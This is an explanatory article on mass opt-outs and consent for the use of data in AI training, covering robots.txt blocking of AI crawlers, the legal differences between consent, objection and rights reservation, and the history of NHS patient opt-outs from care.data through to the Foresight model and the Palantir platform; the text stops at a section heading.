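# Mass opt-outs and consent to the use of data for AI training

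## Opt-outs, consent and exit

An opt-out is a rule that lets an organisation use data unless the person or owner refuses, and the word also means the refusal itself. People and organisations have sent very large numbers of these refusals since 2013. Patients in England have objected to the reuse of their medical records, artists to the training of image generators on their work, and publishers to crawlers, the programs that AI companies use to copy websites. In 2021 a scheme to collect records from family doctors pushed the share of people in England with a national opt-out from below 1% to above 5% (Stanciuc 2026, *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients to opt out*). England has roughly 57 million people, so 5% is more than 2.8 million. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda 2026) cites a count in which 48% of the top news sites in ten countries blocked OpenAI's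 crawlers by the end of 2023. It also cites a 2026 study in which 60.0% of reputable news sites that had a file of instructions for crawlers turned away at least one AI crawler.

Mass opt-outs, such as those by more than a million patients or by most large news sites, are better evidence of what the people who refused wanted than of what everyone else wanted. Someone who looked up the form and sent it in almost certainly did not want the use to go ahead, at least on the terms on offer. It is harder to tell what the great majority of patients, who did nothing in 2021, wanted. Some supported the scheme, some did not care, some meant to refuse but never did, and some had never heard of it. The number of opt-outs does not show how many people were in each group.

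### Training data, crawlers and defaults

Training data is the text, images or records an AI model learns from. Software adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers inside it, often billions of them) until its outputs fit the data better. The finished model carries traces of its training data but doesn't hold a separate, retrievable file for each item. *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), a draft standard at the Internet Engineering Task Force, a body that writes many internet standards, defines AI model training in much the same way, as using an item to modify the learned parameters of a model that generates content. This definition excludes grounding, in which an AI system fetches a page to answer a question, because grounding doesn't change the parameters. A publisher may object to training but not to grounding, or the reverse.

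Much of the training data for general-purpose models comes from the web, and the people who wrote it seldom had a say in its use. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024), in *Data Authenticity, Consent, & Provenance for AI are all broken*, describe developers who bundle data from many places without tracking its original source, its licence or its creators' intentions.

Crawlers are programs that collect web pages automatically, typically following the links on them to find more. OpenAI runs one called GPTBot. Another, CCBot, works for Common Crawl, a non-profit web archive that is a very common source of AI training data. A page can therefore reach a model by at least two routes, and blocking GPTBot does not affect the archived copy. Site owners mostly refuse crawlers through robots.txt, a public text file that tells named crawlers what they may fetch. Lawenda surveyed the websites of five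 countries in October 2026 and found that, among sites that refused AI crawlers this way, the share that also refused CCBot ranged from 18% in Hungary to 53% in Poland.

An opt-in reverses the rule, so the organisation may use the data only if the person or owner agrees first. Both rules leave people the same two choices but differ in the default, meaning what happens to someone who does nothing. Defaults matter a great deal because the existing arrangement "tends to stick", in a phrase of Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein that Lawenda quotes. Two companies that host websites set opposite defaults for AI crawlers. Squarespace leaves its block on them off until the owner selects it, while IdoSell, a Polish platform for online shops, keeps them out until the merchant lets them in. A shopkeeper who never opens the settings page therefore refuses AI crawlers on IdoSell and permits them on Squarespace,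 without having thought about AI. Lawenda uses the term "delegated consent" for a consent signal that a platform sets on behalf of its users.

### Consent, objection, reservation and preference

People use "opt-out" loosely, for acts that differ in who performs them and in what has to happen next. Four of these need separating.

Consent is the most demanding of the three. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, of which the UK keeps its own version, requires a clear affirmative act that is free, specific, informed and unambiguous. In *Orange Romania*, the EU's highest court, the CJEU, quotes the accompanying recital: "Silence, pre-ticked boxes or inactivity should not therefore constitute consent." The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, tells organisations to record who consented, when, how and on what information,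 and to let people withdraw at any time. An organisation running an opt-out scheme for personal data therefore does not have legally valid consent from the people who stayed in, and must rely on another lawful ground, such as a task in the public interest.

Where an organisation does not rely on consent but uses people's data for a public task or its own "legitimate interests", Article 21 of the UK GDPR lets them object. According to *Right to object*, guidance from the regulator, the ICO, the person must give reasons that arise from their own situation. The organisation normally has a month to respond, and it must stop unless it can demonstrate compelling grounds that override the person's interests, or needs the data for legal claims. The right is absolute only for direct marketing. It is narrower for research, and does not apply where the research is necessary for a task in the public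 interest. Unlike someone withdrawing consent, an objector has to make a case, and the organisation is the first to judge it, though the person can then go to the regulator or to court.

EU copyright law lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for automated analysis, unless the rightholder has reserved that use. The right to reserve it is separate from data protection rights and usually belongs to someone other than the people the work describes. Website owners may not hold the rights to what appears on their sites either, as Lawenda notes, so a freelance photographer may depend on a newspaper's web team to opt out for her.

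Stating a preference is the weakest of the four, at least on paper. The vocabulary that Keller and Thomson are drafting lets a website, or anyone else, mark a work as allowed or disallowed for AI training. If there is no statement, the preference is "unknown", and the draft does not specify how an AI company should treat it. A company that receives a preference can choose whether to follow it. Keller and Thomson's earlier version, from April 2026, was blunter: "Preferences do not themselves create rights, obligations, or prohibitions." The recipient often cannot tell whose preference it is, since a line in robots.txt implies only that it came from the server.

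The same line of text can count as more than one of these acts. A line that bars GPTBot may be a reservation of rights in an EU country and only a preference in a country with no such rule. In England, a patient can set the national data opt-out, a single NHS setting that refuses the use of confidential patient information for research and planning. This is separate from filing an Article 21 objection, and a patient can do either without the other. Totals that count all of these as "opt-outs" therefore combine different acts.

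### Exit and voice

Scholars who write about people unhappy with an organisation most often use the economist Albert Hirschman's terms, exit and voice. *Effective Voice* (Frey and Schneider, 2020) quotes his definitions from *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Exit means that customers stop buying a firm's products or that members leave an organisation. Voice means that they "express their dissatisfaction directly to management or to some other authority". Hirschman thought people could use both, and much of his book examines how some kinds of exit weaken voice while others strengthen it.

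Opting out of a dataset resembles a customer's exit from a shop, but any of three things that make her exit effective may be missing. She knew she was a customer, the shop loses her money from the day she leaves, and if enough others follow, the manager has a reason to find out what went wrong.

*Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025), an interview study, uses the term "reluctant data contributor" for someone who would withdraw if they had enough information and a chance to decide. One participant, under the name Maddie, described realising that all her public writing, including her research blogs, was now training data and that she had had no say in this. People in her position are dissatisfied in Hirschman's sense, but they are not included in counts of refusals. Another interviewee, Sabrina, saw no way to refuse AI training except to leave the online community she contributed to. Patients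 in England are better off in this respect, because they can use the national data opt-out and still be treated by the health service.

An opt-out may not reach copies of the data that already exist. *Data Leverage* (Vincent, Li and colleagues, 2020) cites research on people who gave up the dating app Grindr. Only a minority of those who deleted the app tried to close their accounts or remove their data, so the rest could believe they had left while their profiles remained. With AI training, the data may also have passed into a model. Longpre and colleagues judged in 2024 that methods for removing data from a finished model were of limited reliability, because they often failed to remove all of the information or damaged the model in other ways. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026) treats an opt-out as ineffective once a model has ingested the work, and argues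 that no rightholder can find every copy of a work on the web or refuse every AI system one by one. On this evidence, an opt-out mostly governs future collection, so it is more useful the earlier someone learns of the collection.

Departure also does the organisation very little harm in most cases. One person's writing is a minute share of a web-scale training set, and Vincent and colleagues point to many studies in which extra data brings diminishing returns, which implies that losing a little data has little effect. On commercial platforms, Frey and Schneider argue, a user who leaves one community in disgust may even benefit the platform company, because the company can use the departure to build a more accurate profile for advertisers.

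People whose exit goes unnoticed can still use voice, and in 2026 NHS patients did so through several channels. Stanciuc (2026), in *Palantir NHS data platform*, reports that by the end of September more than 44,000 people had filed Article 21 objections to the NHS's Federated Data Platform, which runs on software from the American company Palantir. Separately, the health charity MedAct says that more than 85,000 patients complained formally to their hospitals. Frey and Schneider would call the complaints "affective" voice, which tries to move the people in charge. "Effective" voice, in their terms, produces a binding result through a transparent process, as a vote does. An opt-out falls somewhere between the two, because it is supposed to bind the institution on one person's records but can only persuade it about the programme's future. Even the binding part depends on the institution. The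 campaign group medConfidential (2026), in *Health data research in an AI-enabled world*, complains that NHS patients' choices "are being worked around rather than honoured".

### What a refusal can do

A person can refuse in order to remove their own data, express opposition to the programme, or put pressure on whoever runs it. Most refusals probably combine these motives, and neither a setting in an NHS database nor a line in robots.txt records them.

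Removal is the simplest of these aims and the only one a person can achieve alone. It succeeds if their medical records stay at the doctor's surgery, or their picture stays out of the training set, whatever anyone else decides.

An opt-out can express an objection even if it has no technical effect. One objection to the Federated Data Platform is that Palantir's involvement undermines trust in the confidentiality of NHS data, which is at least partly a worry about the objectors' own records. Campaigners also object to the company's work for the Israeli military and for US immigration enforcement. Taking one's own hospital data off the platform doesn't affect either contract, so for people with that motive, opting out is a protest. Such protest is fairly common among technology users. In a survey that Vincent and colleagues cite, 30% of respondents had already stopped or changed their use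 of a technology to protest against a company, and half were interested in doing so.

Mass opt-outs put pressure on AI companies when many people take part or when the missing data is especially valuable. Vincent and colleagues use the term "data strike" for withholding or deleting data to reduce what an organisation can train and run its systems on. Because of diminishing returns, a small strike spread at random will have little effect. They suggest that strikers can do better by withholding a particular kind of data or by recruiting heavy users, whose contributions matter more. For deletion to work, the law must also make companies retrain or delete the models they built on the deleted data. There is at least one precedent for this. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission forced a company to delete customers' photos and the facial recognition models it had trained on them.

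Fear of a larger strike can also create pressure. In August 2026 James Frith, the UK minister for health innovation, wrote to a parliamentary committee that the government might not achieve the benefits of its ten-year health plan if patients stopped sharing their data, as Stanciuc reports. At the time, the recent increase in opt-outs amounted to about 0.1% of the population.

These motives matter for consent because they reflect different objections. A patient who wants her records left alone objects to the use itself. A patient who opts out because of Palantir might accept the same research under another contractor, but the national data opt-out covers research and planning in general, so she also refuses many uses she may not mind. Her opt-out is real, but it is a poor guide to whether she would agree to a particular study.

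### The cases

The main cases run from 2013 to 2026. The first was care.data, a programme to bring GP records together in a national database, which medConfidential dates to 2013–2016.

| Who refused | What they refused | When | By what means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients in England | care.data | 2013 to 2016 | Type 1 opt-outs (identifiable records must not leave the GP practice for purposes beyond care) and Type 2 opt-outs (the national NHS data body must not pass identifiable data on) |
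| Patients in England | General Practice Data for Planning and Research, a new national collection of GP records | 2021 | Type 1 opt-outs and the national data opt-out, which had replaced Type 2 in 2018 |
| Patients in England | The Federated Data Platform and Palantir's part in it | 2026 | National data opt-outs, Article 21 objections, complaints to hospitals |
| Artists | Training of image generators on their work | From 2022 | Do-not-train registries, which list works that their makers want kept out of training data |
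| News publishers | Copying of their pages by AI crawlers | From 2023 | Lines in robots.txt that name the crawlers |
| Owners of ordinary websites, or platforms on their behalf | AI training, and in some cases AI search as well | Measured in 2026 | robots.txt, often in a version that the platform wrote |

In the health cases, unlike the others, a single health service runs the scheme, keeps the list of refusals and can change its plans when the list grows. A publisher or artist faces many AI companies, each of which decides for itself what to do about a refusal.

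## Patients' opt-outs from care.data and the 2021 GP data collection

General practitioners (GPs), England's family doctors, hold the health service's fullest record of most patients. The NHS has tried twice to combine those records in a national database, with care.data from 2013 and General Practice Data for Planning and Research from 2021. More than a million patients refused each time, and neither collection has gone ahead. The refusals played little part in stopping care.data. NHS England paused the programme two years before anyone had counted them, and during those two years most refusals had no effect on the data.

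### What care.data would have collected

The care.data programme relied on the Health and Social Care Act 2012. According to *Media content analysis of general practitioners' reactions to care.data*, the Act required GPs in England to upload electronic patient records to a central database for research, audit and service planning. Because this duty fell on practices, patients who objected had to opt out individually.

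NHS England, which runs the health service, led care.data. The Health and Social Care Information Centre (HSCIC), the national NHS data body that became NHS Digital in August 2016, planned to collect coded entries from GP records, such as diagnoses, prescriptions and referrals, but not doctors' free-text notes. Each record would include identifiers such as the NHS number, date of birth and postcode, so that the HSCIC could link it to Hospital Episode Statistics, its long-standing database of hospital visits.

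medConfidential's *What actually happened with care.data?* describes the goal as making the linked records available to any organisation that wanted them. That is an opponent's summary, and organisations did have to apply. But the range of recipients was wide. When the HSCIC (2016) audited 25 organisations that held its existing data, the list included the private health company BUPA, management consultancies, a city council and several universities.

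NHS England first expected 75% of practices to be sending data by September 2013, and it planned to inform patients through a poster in the surgery. The Information Commissioner said a poster would not meet the legal duty to inform people fairly. In October 2013 NHS England postponed the extraction while it worked out how to tell the public.

### The leaflet and the two opt-outs

In January 2014, NHS England posted a leaflet about care.data, *Better information means better care*, to an estimated 22 million homes. It cost £1 million, according to Digital Health News' *Care.data campaign leaflet slammed* (2014), and most of the text described the benefits of the scheme. The leaflet had no opt-out form, and patients who objected had to ask their GP to record the objection. Phil Booth of medConfidential complained that people would think they needed an appointment. The leaflets were unaddressed,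 and medConfidential says they did not reach households that had opted out of junk mail.

In a survey of 1,400 members of the public, 23% remembered receiving the leaflet about care.data and 45% did not understand the scheme. In another survey, 80% of 600 GPs felt that they did not know enough about it, though patients were supposed to ask them for information.

Patients could opt out in two ways. The 2016 *Review of Data Security, Consent and Opt-Outs* by Dame Fiona Caldicott, the National Data Guardian and official adviser on patient confidentiality, traces both to official promises. In April 2013 the health secretary, Jeremy Hunt, said that the NHS would respect the objection of any patient who did not want their GP record shared with the HSCIC. This became the Type 1 opt-out. That September an HSCIC guide added a right to stop confidential information from leaving the HSCIC in identifiable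 form. This became the Type 2 opt-out, which covered data from hospitals as well as GPs.

If a patient had only a Type 1 opt-out, her GP record stayed in the surgery, but the HSCIC could still pass on her hospital record. If she had only a Type 2, her GP record would go to the HSCIC, which could not pass it on with her name attached. Anyone who wanted both protections needed both codes on their record, and some surgeries did not know this. One patient who had asked for the second opt-out wrote in a public comment to NHS England that the practice "didn't appear to understand this one".

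Press coverage turned hostile as the leaflets arrived. According to medConfidential, officials assured the public that insurers would never use GP data, and 48 hours later a report appeared by insurers who had used hospital data from the HSCIC's predecessor. On 18 February 2014 NHS England paused care.data after criticism from the Royal College of General Practitioners, the British Medical Association and Healthwatch England, a patients' watchdog. It then planned pilots in four areas (Leeds, West Hampshire, Somerset, and Blackburn with Darwen), but they never collected any data.

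### Two years without effect

The HSCIC was still passing on identifiable data about patients who had opted out in early 2014, although they could reasonably have thought it had stopped. In January 2015 NHS England explained in *Important information on data sharing opt out* that the opt-out for care.data was "not currently live". Type 2 opt-outs were meant to cover hospital data that the HSCIC was already sending out, so pausing care.data did not protect those patients.

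Three obstacles delayed action on patients' refusals. Surgeries recorded the refusals as codes in GP records, and the HSCIC was to receive those codes when it extracted the records for care.data. Once the programme stopped, the HSCIC had no list of who had refused. It also had no legal power to collect the list separately until the health secretary issued a Direction, a formal order, in 2015. It then needed a second Direction, issued in April 2016, to settle when it should uphold a refusal.

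The other two reasons were capacity and safety. The HSCIC's chair, Kingsley Manning, told the Commons Health Committee that the organisation lacked the "resources or processes to handle such a significant level of objections", according to Digital Health News' *Delay to 700,000 patient opt-outs* (2015). He also worried that a Type 2 opt-out, read literally, would stop the HSCIC from passing on the details that screening services need to invite people for tests. This was a reasonable concern, because patients who objected to research were unlikely to have meant to give up breast screening. But the problem came from how officials had worded the offer, and clearer wording in 2013 would have avoided it.

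medConfidential complained to the ICO in June 2015. The ICO found that the HSCIC had broken data protection law by processing people's data unfairly, outside their reasonable expectations, because "the offer of a patient opt out was made but not implemented". It chose not to issue an enforcement notice. Instead the HSCIC signed an undertaking on 19 April 2016 to put a working system in place within six months. It also had to write to everyone who had received data sets between January 2014 and April 2016, tell them not to pass the data on, and ask them to destroy the data where possible and take a corrected set. Where a recipient had already used the records in a study, destroying them might no longer be possible.

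### How many people had refused

The undertaking gives the number of affected patients as approximately 700,000, a figure that is still cited. The first official count, published the next day in HSCIC's *Care Information Choices, England* (2016), showed that 2.2% of more than 56 million patients, or about 1.2 million people, had a Type 2 opt-out. Digital Health News explained at the time that the lower number was an estimate HSCIC had made from information supplied by GP software companies, before it could read the codes itself. Some of the gap may be people who opted out after the estimate, but 1.2 million is the better figure for April 2016.

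The figure is still not an exact count of individual decisions. On 21 April, 185 practices had declined or not yet agreed to send in their lists, and another 38 could not do so through the usual system, compared with 7,628 that could. The HSCIC could not uphold refusals at the missing practices. *NHS national data opt-outs* (Tazare, Henderson and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2017 analysis suggesting that a small number of practices had also inflated the figure by opting patients out by default. That might help explain why rates ranged from 0.2% in one area to more than 13% in Oldham.

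Type 1 opt-outs are harder to count. HSCIC's *Care Information Choices* (May 2016) reports 1,461,877 Type 1 codes in GP records, but a patient who had been with two practices could appear twice. Adding the two types together would count many people more than once, so there is no reliable total for everyone who refused care.data.

### What a Type 2 opt-out covered

The HSCIC began to apply the refusals on 29 April 2016. They did not apply to a patient's own care, disclosures required by law, the control of infectious disease, official statistics, the national cancer registry, or cases of overriding public interest. They also did not apply where the computer system could not process them. The Direction named the Cancer Waiting Times system, which officials thought too costly to change.

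The widest exception was for anonymised information. Type 2 opt-outs applied only to "confidential" data, and the Direction did not count data anonymised under the ICO's code of practice as confidential. In 2015–16 the HSCIC audited 25 recipients. Sixteen held pseudonymised patient-level records, in which a code replaced the name but each person still had a separate entry. Only five held data that the HSCIC classed as identifiable.

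medConfidential went back to the regulator in July 2016. medConfidential's *Complaint about objections to dissemination of data from the HSCIC* (2016) objected that hospital data on patients who had opted out was still leaving the HSCIC. The reply, ICO's *Complaint about objections to dissemination of data from the HSCIC* (2016), took the main issue to be whether that data was anonymous enough to fall outside the opt-out. The regulator did not take the undertaking to have failed. In ICO's *Statement on NHS Digital (formerly HSCIC) follow-up report* (2017) it said that it was broadly satisfied, with a small amount of work left to do. By the official definition, then, the NHS was honouring the refusals. A patient who had understood "opt out" to mean that her hospital history would stay put would probably not have agreed.

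### The Caldicott review and closure

Hunt commissioned the Caldicott review in September 2015, just as the pilots were due to begin. It held eight focus groups, surveyed more than 400 patients and service users online, and took evidence from doctors, researchers and campaigners. The evidence showed that people did not understand their choices, and that many professionals were unsure what they could share. The review conceded that it was hard to say that patients had consented to uses "that they cannot anticipate" under procedures they could not understand.

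Caldicott considered an opt-in and decided against it. She reasoned that people expect safe medicines, monitoring of outbreaks and local services, all of which need data on a large share of the population. Most focus group participants supported such uses, and many had never thought about the matter. An opt-out would allow the data to be shared while letting the worried minority withdraw. That is a defensible compromise, though it includes the data of people who have never thought about the question.

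She proposed a new opt-out from uses of confidential data beyond a patient's own care. People would state their choice once, and every health and care organisation would follow it. She recommended testing with the public whether to offer a single choice or two, one covering research and the other covering local services and the running of the NHS. Neither version would apply to data anonymised to the ICO's standard. She also wanted all records to go to the HSCIC eventually, even those of people who opted out, so that it could remove identifying details and produce complete data sets. This would have ended the Type 1 opt-out in its existing form, and she advised keeping it unchanged until the public had been consulted.

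The review's remit did not include care.data, but the review said the government should consider the programme's future in light of the findings. The government published the review in July 2016 and closed care.data the same month. NHS Digital's *National data opt out Direction 2017* (2017) records the order to build a single opt-out, the national data opt-out, which replaced Type 2 on 25 May 2018. By then the Type 2 share had gradually risen to 2.4%, according to NHS Digital's *[MI] Care Information Choices, England* (2018), and NHS Digital carried those refusals over. Type 1 remained, although Caldicott had wanted the new model to replace both older opt-outs.

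### Why care.data failed

One common explanation is that the scheme was sound but poorly communicated. *Better information means better care* made up nearly all of the public campaign, and *Facilitating the ethical use of health data for the benefit of society* cites an analysis that found no press conference, no national television campaign and no supporting media except a web animation.

Carter, Laurie and Dixon-Woods (2015) argue in *The social licence for research* that care.data lacked a social licence. A social licence is the public's continuing acceptance of an activity, which can be missing even when the activity is legal. The sociologist Everett Hughes used the idea in the 1950s for professions whose work needs more than regulatory permission, and it later became common in arguments about mining companies. Carter and colleagues cite earlier findings that people cooperate with research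 when they see it as voluntary, reciprocal, free of exploitation and directed to the public good. They conclude that care.data lacked a licence because the assurances meant to earn trust were defective, because the scheme broke with people's expectation that GPs keep confidences, and because it was unclear whether the programme was a public good, given who might get the data.

Public comments from the time fit the second reason well. *You hoped we would sleep walk* quotes people who said patients would stop being honest with their doctors if outside agencies might read their records. Another commenter would have welcomed "the gifting of information" for the common good, but thought the organisers had been patronising and disingenuous and would have to apologise first.

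If poor communication was the problem, a better leaflet would have reduced opt-outs, whereas if the social licence was missing, telling more people might well have increased them. Opt-outs rose steeply in 2021 as awareness grew, which supports Carter and colleagues' social licence explanation. However, most of what people heard that summer was critical, so the rise is weak evidence about what a good campaign would have done. The social licence account also explains failures more easily than it predicts them, because it is hard to tell that a licence is absent until people protest.

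### What the failure cost research

Researchers had grounds for complaint. *Using routinely recorded data in the UK to assess outcomes*, written by a team that wanted NHS records to follow up patients in a clinical trial, describes how the HSCIC suspended data applications during its internal inquiry into care.data. The team had public funding and a public purpose, but could not get data that a public body already held. The team suggests that care.data may have caused or contributed to the delay, and regards the loss of 2.2% of the population's records and of public trust as the longer-term harm.

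An ethical argument from the duty of easy rescue also supports the researchers' side. It holds that people ought to help others when they can do a good deal of good with very little sacrifice, and letting researchers use a well-protected medical record may be such a case. The argument is stronger for well-run research than for care.data, because the patient's sacrifice is small only if the protection works, and in 2014 the public had just learned that insurers had used hospital data.

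The harm from closing the programme is also easy to confuse with harm from other causes. Applications were suspended after the scandal over hospital data, two years before the closure. With the closure itself, researchers lost a linked national data set that nobody had yet built. They still had other sources, including the Clinical Practice Research Datalink, which holds de-identified GP records from a large proportion of UK practices. Studies that Tazare and colleagues cite found it broadly representative of the population by age, sex, ethnicity and deprivation up to May 2021. Losing care.data probably made research on some questions slower and narrower, especially on rare conditions, but nobody knows how much slower because there is nothing to compare with.

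### The 2021 collection

The government launched General Practice Data for Planning and Research on 12 May 2021. NHS Digital, formerly the HSCIC, would collect pseudonymised, coded GP records for the whole of England and supply them in near real time for planning services and for research into cancer, heart disease and Covid-19. Patients had six weeks, until 23 June, to opt out.

Security specialists, the Chartered Institute for IT and a coalition of privacy groups objected within a month, mainly because patients had heard so little about the collection. NHS Digital postponed it by two months on 8 June, then dropped the start date altogether on 20 July. Even then, a poll by the consumer group Which? suggested that about half of adults in England did not know about the scheme.

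Computer Weekly's *Over a million opt out of NHS data-sharing* cites government figures showing that patients registered 107,249 national data opt-outs in May 2021 and 1,275,153 in June. June alone brought slightly more opt-outs than the roughly 1.2 million Type 2 opt-outs that the HSCIC had counted in April 2016, more than two years after the care.data leaflet. Opting out had also become easier, because patients could set a national data opt-out online instead of going through their surgery.

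But the national data opt-out would not have kept a GP record out of the new database, because it governs how confidential data is used after NHS bodies hold it. To keep the record out, a patient still had to submit a Type 1 opt-out to their practice. Some of the people in the June figure may have thought they had stopped the collection when they had only restricted later use of their data. The figure also leaves out anyone who submitted only a Type 1 form.

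In July 2021, NHS Digital said it would start collecting the data only after meeting three criteria, which the health minister Jo Churchill set out to GPs. It had to be able to delete records already uploaded if patients later opted out, clear the backlog of opt-out forms, and build a secure environment where researchers could analyse the data without taking copies away. Churchill also promised a publicity campaign before collection began. The criteria addressed some of the main complaints. The first was a real gain for patients, because the original plan would have kept the past records of anyone who opted out late.

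No start date has been set since. In early 2024, Tazare and colleagues described the database as one that the government had "planned to create". In 2026 it still appears to be neither running nor formally cancelled.

### Who opted out

Tazare and colleagues, most of them epidemiologists at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, used the NHS's published weekly totals to see which groups of patients had opted out. They compared the end of May 2021 with the end of June, broke the totals down by age, sex and area, and matched 6,570 GP practices to the official deprivation index for their postcodes.

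In that month 1,339,862 people opted out, and the share of registered patients with a national data opt-out rose from 2.77% to 4.97%. The count is about 65,000 higher than the government's figure for June, perhaps because the two periods start and end on slightly different days. Stanciuc's 2026 article puts the share before the scheme below 1%, but in the official series it had already reached 2.4% in March 2018.

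| Group | End of May 2021 | End of June 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| All registered patients | 2.77% | 4.97% |
| Women and girls | 3.02% | 5.53% |
| Men and boys | 2.51% | 4.41% |
| Aged 40 to 49 | 2.89% | 6.04% |

The opt-out rate rose most, in relative terms, among people in their forties (109%), and ended highest among people in their thirties (6.37%). It was lowest among children under ten (1.38%), and was 2.77% among people aged 90 or over. The age pattern looks like a response to that summer's news, because before June it had resembled the one researchers found in 2017.

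Opt-out rates varied more by place than by sex or age. Among the 107 local health areas, rates at the end of June ranged from 2.31% in Doncaster to 11.35% in Oldham, and the relative increase over the month ranged from 14% in Blackpool to 220% in Leicester. Tazare and colleagues found no clear link between a practice's opt-out rate and the deprivation of its area. This is only weak evidence against the idea that mass refusal is concentrated among the well-off or the poor. The deprivation index describes the neighbourhood around the surgery rather than the patient, so the study could have missed a link between individual wealth and refusal. The researchers also could not examine ethnicity, which the 2017 analysis had linked to opting out, with higher rates among Black patients than among white or Asian patients.

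### What missing records do to a study

Tazare and colleagues warn that opt-outs shrink samples and can bias results. To illustrate the effect of smaller samples, they use the example of a rare cancer whose yearly incidence rises from 1 to 1.22 per 100,000 people. A study following 10 million adults for a year would have an 80% chance of detecting the rise. That chance would fall to 78% if 5% of people opted out at random, and to 71% if 20% did. At the opt-out rates England has seen, the loss is therefore small for a study of the whole population. It matters more for small groups, especially if their members are more likely to opt out.

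Bias is the more serious problem, because a larger sample does not remove it. Tazare and colleagues imagine a study of whether anxiety raises the risk of a rare cancer, in a population where the two are unrelated. If anxious people opt out more often but cancer patients do not, the estimate stays correct but is less precise. If both conditions affect the chance of opting out, the remaining records can show a link that does not exist.

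In an invented population, 10% of people have anxiety and 1% have the cancer, with the same rate among anxious people and everyone else. If 5% of people with neither condition opt out, 15% of those with one, and 45% of those with both, then 0.65% of anxious patients in the remaining records have the cancer, against 0.90% of everyone else, and anxiety seems to protect people from it. If only 25% of people with both conditions had opted out, the two figures would have been almost equal, at 0.88% and 0.90%. The size of the error depends on how the reasons for opting out combine, and it can be large even when the national opt-out rate is modest.

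Researchers cannot measure the bias that opt-outs introduce, because the records that would reveal it are the ones patients have withdrawn. Tazare and colleagues acknowledge that they could not say how much opt-outs had biased any actual study, and their anxiety example is hypothetical. One survey they cite even suggests that people with experience of mental illness tend to be more willing to share data. Their warning is best read as a reason to distrust small effects in these records, and they do not estimate how many published findings are wrong.

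### What the refusals changed

When NHS England paused care.data in February 2014, it could not have known how many people had opted out, but it did know that doctors' organisations and the press opposed the programme. In Hirschman's terms, voice (public objection) stopped the programme before exit (opting out) had been recorded. The Type 2 opt-outs were also carried out only because medConfidential complained to the ICO.

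The 2021 numbers probably had more influence, because NHS Digital published them as they came in and ministers could see the total rising. The first postponement, on 8 June, came early in the surge and after several public warnings, so it was probably due more to critics than to opt-outs. But by the time NHS Digital abandoned the start date in July, more than a million people had opted out in a single month, and each further week of argument was likely to lose it more records. The promise to delete data after a late opt-out is the clearest concession to people who opted out rather than to those who complained.

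The opt-outs did not stop outside organisations from receiving hospital records, and the legal powers behind care.data stayed in force after the programme closed, as medConfidential notes. The government is still trying to link GP and hospital records. Digital Health News reports that new legislation will require practices and hospitals to share data for a single patient record.

The opt-outs outlasted the collection that had provoked them. The national opt-out rate was 5.39% in November 2021 and 5.40% in January 2024, two and a half years after NHS Digital shelved the collection. Few people seem to have opted back in, so most of those who opted out in June 2021 are probably still missing from studies unrelated to it.

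## NHS data after 2021: the Foresight model and the Palantir platform

The national data opt-out covers confidential patient information. NHS England does not count a record as confidential patient information once staff have removed the details that identify the patient, so it can still use de-identified records of people who opted out. Type 2 opt-outs had the same limit, and Caldicott kept it in the model she proposed to replace them. Since 2021, this limit has largely determined how far opting out could affect two much bigger projects: Foresight, an AI model that researchers trained on the records of about 57 million people, and the Federated Data Platform, which runs on Palantir's software.

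medConfidential's *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025), a complaint about Foresight, explains what de-identification involves. NHS England replaces the name, address, date of birth and NHS number with a code, and leaves every other field as it was. The code links all of a person's events together. If a woman has given birth three or more times, the dates of those births are almost certainly unique to her, so someone who knew them could find her record and read every other diagnosis in it.

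NHS England says that researchers work inside its Secure Data Environment, which only approved users can enter, and that staff check results before they leave. These controls make it much harder to identify anyone, but they don't make the records any less detailed. According to ICO guidance quoted by medConfidential, data with names swapped for codes is still personal data. NHS England described Foresight's training data as anonymised, according to DESIblitz. The difference matters to patients because the legal right to object applies only to personal data.

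### What Foresight learned from

Foresight started as a smaller hospital project. *Foresight* (2022) describes software that turned the text of hospital records into coded concepts and then forecast a patient's next disorders, drugs or procedures. Five clinicians tested it on simulated patients.

The national version uses events that the NHS had already coded, and learns to predict the next event in a patient's history from the earlier ones, much as a chatbot predicts the next word. According to NHS England's *Foresight AI case study*, the training data contained more than 10 billion events of over 40,000 types, from November 2018 to December 2023. Researchers at University College London and King's College London trained the model inside the Secure Data Environment. Amazon Web Services and Databricks supplied the computing power, without access to the data or the model.

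NHS England's case study mentions hospital admissions, vaccinations and "other medical records". The fullest list of the data is in *CCU078*, an entry in the public catalogue of Health Data Research UK, the charity whose data centre arranged the researchers' access. It lists 29 data sets, including records of hospital visits, deaths, dispensed medicines, maternity care and mental health services. One is the GP data that the NHS began collecting in 2020 for research and planning on Covid-19. The researchers may not have used all the data they accessed in the model, but GP leaders complained that the GP data had been used, and NHS England didn't deny this in its reply.

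medConfidential describes the pandemic data set as the entire coded GP history of every patient in England who had no Type 1 opt-out, and says that collection was still going on in July 2025. So although the government shelved its permanent GP collection in 2021, the NHS already held a national copy of most GP records.

### Whether opted-out patients are in the model

A Type 1 opt-out kept a patient's GP record out of Foresight, because the record never left the surgery. ZME Science reports that the opt-out did not cover hospital visits, vaccination records or national registries. A patient with a Type 1 opt-out could therefore still have her hospital history in the training data.

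The national data opt-out made no difference. According to DESIblitz, the NHS said this was because the data was de-identified. The figure of 57 million fits this account because it is roughly the whole population of England, even though more than three million people had a national opt-out by the time the researchers got access.

medConfidential points to a separate exemption. Emergency rules allowed NHS bodies to ignore the national opt-out for work on Covid-19, which medConfidential accepts was legitimate. But the emergency notices expired in 2023, and HDR UK dates Foresight's approval to 22 December of that year. The project's title refers to the pandemic, while its summary promises "a single model for all diseases in all individuals". NHS England also listed uses beyond Covid-19 among its future aims. It is hard to see Foresight as only a Covid project, and without the Covid exemption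 the case for including people who had opted out rests on de-identification alone.

There is a good scientific reason to want everyone's records. NHS England says that data on the whole population lets researchers study minority groups and rare diseases that smaller data sets miss, and leaving out people who refused could bias the model. But the same reasoning would apply to many studies, and if officials always accepted it, the opt-out would have little effect.

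### The GPs' objection and the pause

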